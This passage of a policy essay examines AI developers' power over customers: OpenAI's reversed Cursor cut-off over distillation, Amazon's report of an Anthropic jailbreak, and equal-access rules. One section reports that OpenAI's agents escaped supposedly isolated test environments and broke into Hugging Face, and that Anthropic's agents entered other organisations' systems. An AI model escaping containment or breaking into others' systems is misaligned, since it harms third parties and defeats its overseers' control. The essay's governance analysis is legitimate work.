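OpenAI never carried out the cut-off, and on 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The agreement strengthens protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.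 Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. 송 (2026), *오픈AI, 8월 통보한 그록 빌드 차단 철회…GPT-6 아스트라·솔 6.2 계속 쓴다*, reports that better defences against distillation were a condition, and that the success rate of attempts to extract a model's reasoning fell from 54.0% to 0.2%.

Musk's admission makes OpenAI's stated reason credible, but the planned cut-off was poorly suited to preventing distillation. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. If their requests still passed through Cursor's software, SpaceX might have been able to collect the answers. OpenAI would have gained a direct account with each programmer,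 which would have helped it monitor their use but also sell to them.

OpenAI also stood to gain commercially. The market research company IDC (2026) judged that OpenAI's withdrawal would strengthen Codex. Anthropic's Claude Code also competes with Cursor, but Anthropic promised to increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. IDC considers Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing power a plausible reason. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. If IDC is right, whether a developer supplies a competitor depends partly on what else the two companies need from each other, and a start-up with no data centres to rent out has much less to offer.

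The case shows that a developer can get better terms just by announcing a cut-off, though other motives probably played a part. TechCrunch suggests that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public. OpenAI never cut the programmers off, so the case doesn't show how many would have left.

Brookings argues that a cut-off can destroy a competitor only if the competitor has no alternative, and that most companies in early 2026 had one. If all the large American developers refused to supply a company, it could still use open-weight Chinese models. A ban on Chinese models would remove that option, which by itself would increase American developers' power over their customers.

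### Amazon's part in the Fable 5 order

A provider can also hurt a competitor by reporting it to the government. Before the June order, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's newest models with senior officials. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes this to one unnamed person. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, says that a phone call from Jassy triggered the order. The newsletter aicentral, in *Investor and Informant*, reports that he called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies also contacted officials that Thursday and Friday. If so, Jassy's call may have contributed to the order without being decisive.

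Amazon had several interests in the outcome. It had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, according to aicentral, and it ran much of Anthropic's computing. It also sells models that compete with Claude, and the order didn't affect any of them.

Amazon did not confirm that Jassy had spoken to officials about Anthropic. A spokesperson quoted in insider.gr's *Amazon* said governments often ask large cloud providers for their views on possible security risks, and that Amazon does not share details of those conversations. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials acted reluctantly, after Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding.

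Amazon was probably not trying to harm a rival. It has invested in Anthropic and earns money from hosting Claude, so it stands to lose money when Anthropic loses business. Its researchers had also found a real way past the safeguards, even if Anthropic is right that the results were minor. A company that finds such a flaw should report it.

The problem is how the report reached the government. Officials acted within about a day of the reported call, their letter did not explain the danger in detail, and nobody outside government could tell how much weight they gave a competitor's findings. A small developer with a similar concern about an Amazon model would probably not have reached the Treasury Secretary. It would be safer to send all such reports to CAISI, require the sender to declare its financial interests, and give the accused developer a day or two to respond unless the danger is immediate.

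### When approved developers cause the harm

In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared OpenAI for its classified networks. In July OpenAI's agents escaped supposedly isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic's agents also entered other organisations' systems during tests.

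Vetting would probably not have prevented this. A buyer usually checks who owns a supplier, how it protects data and what its contract allows. None of these checks shows whether a developer can contain its agents during a test. A company's approval as a supplier is therefore weak evidence that it experiments safely.

An offshore host that only runs someone else's finished model is unlikely to cause this kind of accident, because it has no training runs or hacking tests for agents to escape from. The danger comes from building and testing very capable agents, which only a few companies can do. Such an accident may harm a third party like Hugging Face without harming those companies' customers.

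Defenders of approved developers can point to OpenAI's response, since an unknown host might have deleted its logs and said nothing. OpenAI published a technical report and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the case. It also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

But OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face was already investigating by then, so silence would have been risky. The later report and the access for outside investigators seem more voluntary, although OpenAI also had a reputation to repair.

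The AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, which suggests that developers either reported them late or did not think the duty applied to tests. A rule that explicitly covered accidents in testing and training would remove that excuse.

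Even so, known developers are easier to hold to account after an accident. Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in after 15 state attorneys general had written to the company, according to a headline that appeared alongside The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The state could question the company and demand its records, which would have been harder with an anonymous host abroad. This accountability is a reason to inspect known developers' tests, but it does not show that the tests are safe.

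### Equal access and dangerous customers

Ramzanali and Rajan propose limiting developers' power with a rule like those that once required telephone companies to serve everyone on the same terms. A developer could not unreasonably discriminate in price, speed or quality between customers in similar situations, and its own products would count as customers. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) would also forbid developers from cutting off a customer for competing with them or using the customer's data to copy its product.

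The rule would probably have protected Windsurf, since an Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. The Cursor case is harder because OpenAI could argue that a company whose owner has broken OpenAI's terms is not in a similar situation to other coding tools. A sensible court might reply that OpenAI should first have tried stricter conditions, as it did in December.

Unlike a telephone company, which does not have to judge what its customers say, a developer has to refuse some requests and some customers. Ramzanali and Rajan accept this and give terrorists and criminal groups as examples of customers a developer may turn away. This is difficult because developers usually have only suspicions about their customers.

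A model that is good at hacking might attract 1,000 applicants, 10 of whom are attackers. A cautious developer might refuse 50 applicants, including 8 of the attackers. If the law let it refuse only those against whom it had strong evidence, it might refuse 10 applicants, including 5 attackers. The law would then let in 37 more honest applicants and 3 more attackers. This would be an excellent trade for a model that drafts letters, but a terrible one for a model that can break into a power grid.

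The sensible compromise is to require equal terms for general models with their standard safeguards and to let developers be more selective about who gets versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI already separates its models in roughly this way. The line will never be perfectly clear, because a model that is very good at programming is usually also good at finding software flaws. A developer could also call a competitor dangerous just to drive it out of the market. Requiring developers to explain restrictions in writing and to hold their own products to the same conditions would make that harder.

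Publishing the criteria would help small, honest applicants. Anthropic already publishes most of its requirements for cyber work, but not how US officials judge applicants for the highest level. Attackers would also learn something about what to fake, which is a reason to keep the methods for detecting fraud secret, but not the criteria.

An appeal has to be quick to be useful. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed, and a start-up that depends on one model might not survive a longer dispute. An outside reviewer could decide within a few weeks. During the review, the customer should keep ordinary access, but the developer could suspend anything that might help with an attack. Customers whom a developer has removed now depend largely on its goodwill, and the same reviewer could hear their complaints.

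Existing competition law offers less protection. Brookings notes that American law does not necessarily stop even a monopolist from refusing to deal with a competitor, and doubts that Congress will change this soon. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars certain large platforms from favouring their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

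These remedies restrain powerful providers without making them smaller. An authority can also avoid creating so much power in the first place. If C's model is open-weight and the authority's concern is C's own service, the authority can approve a monitored host, D, to run the same model. Suppose 20 of C's 30 units then move to D, 3 to A, 2 to B and 2 offshore, while 3 stop. The concentration score rises to about 3,930 instead of 4,850, and 98% of the remaining use is monitored instead of 89%. This would not help if the concern were a hidden flaw in C's weights, because D would run the same weights.
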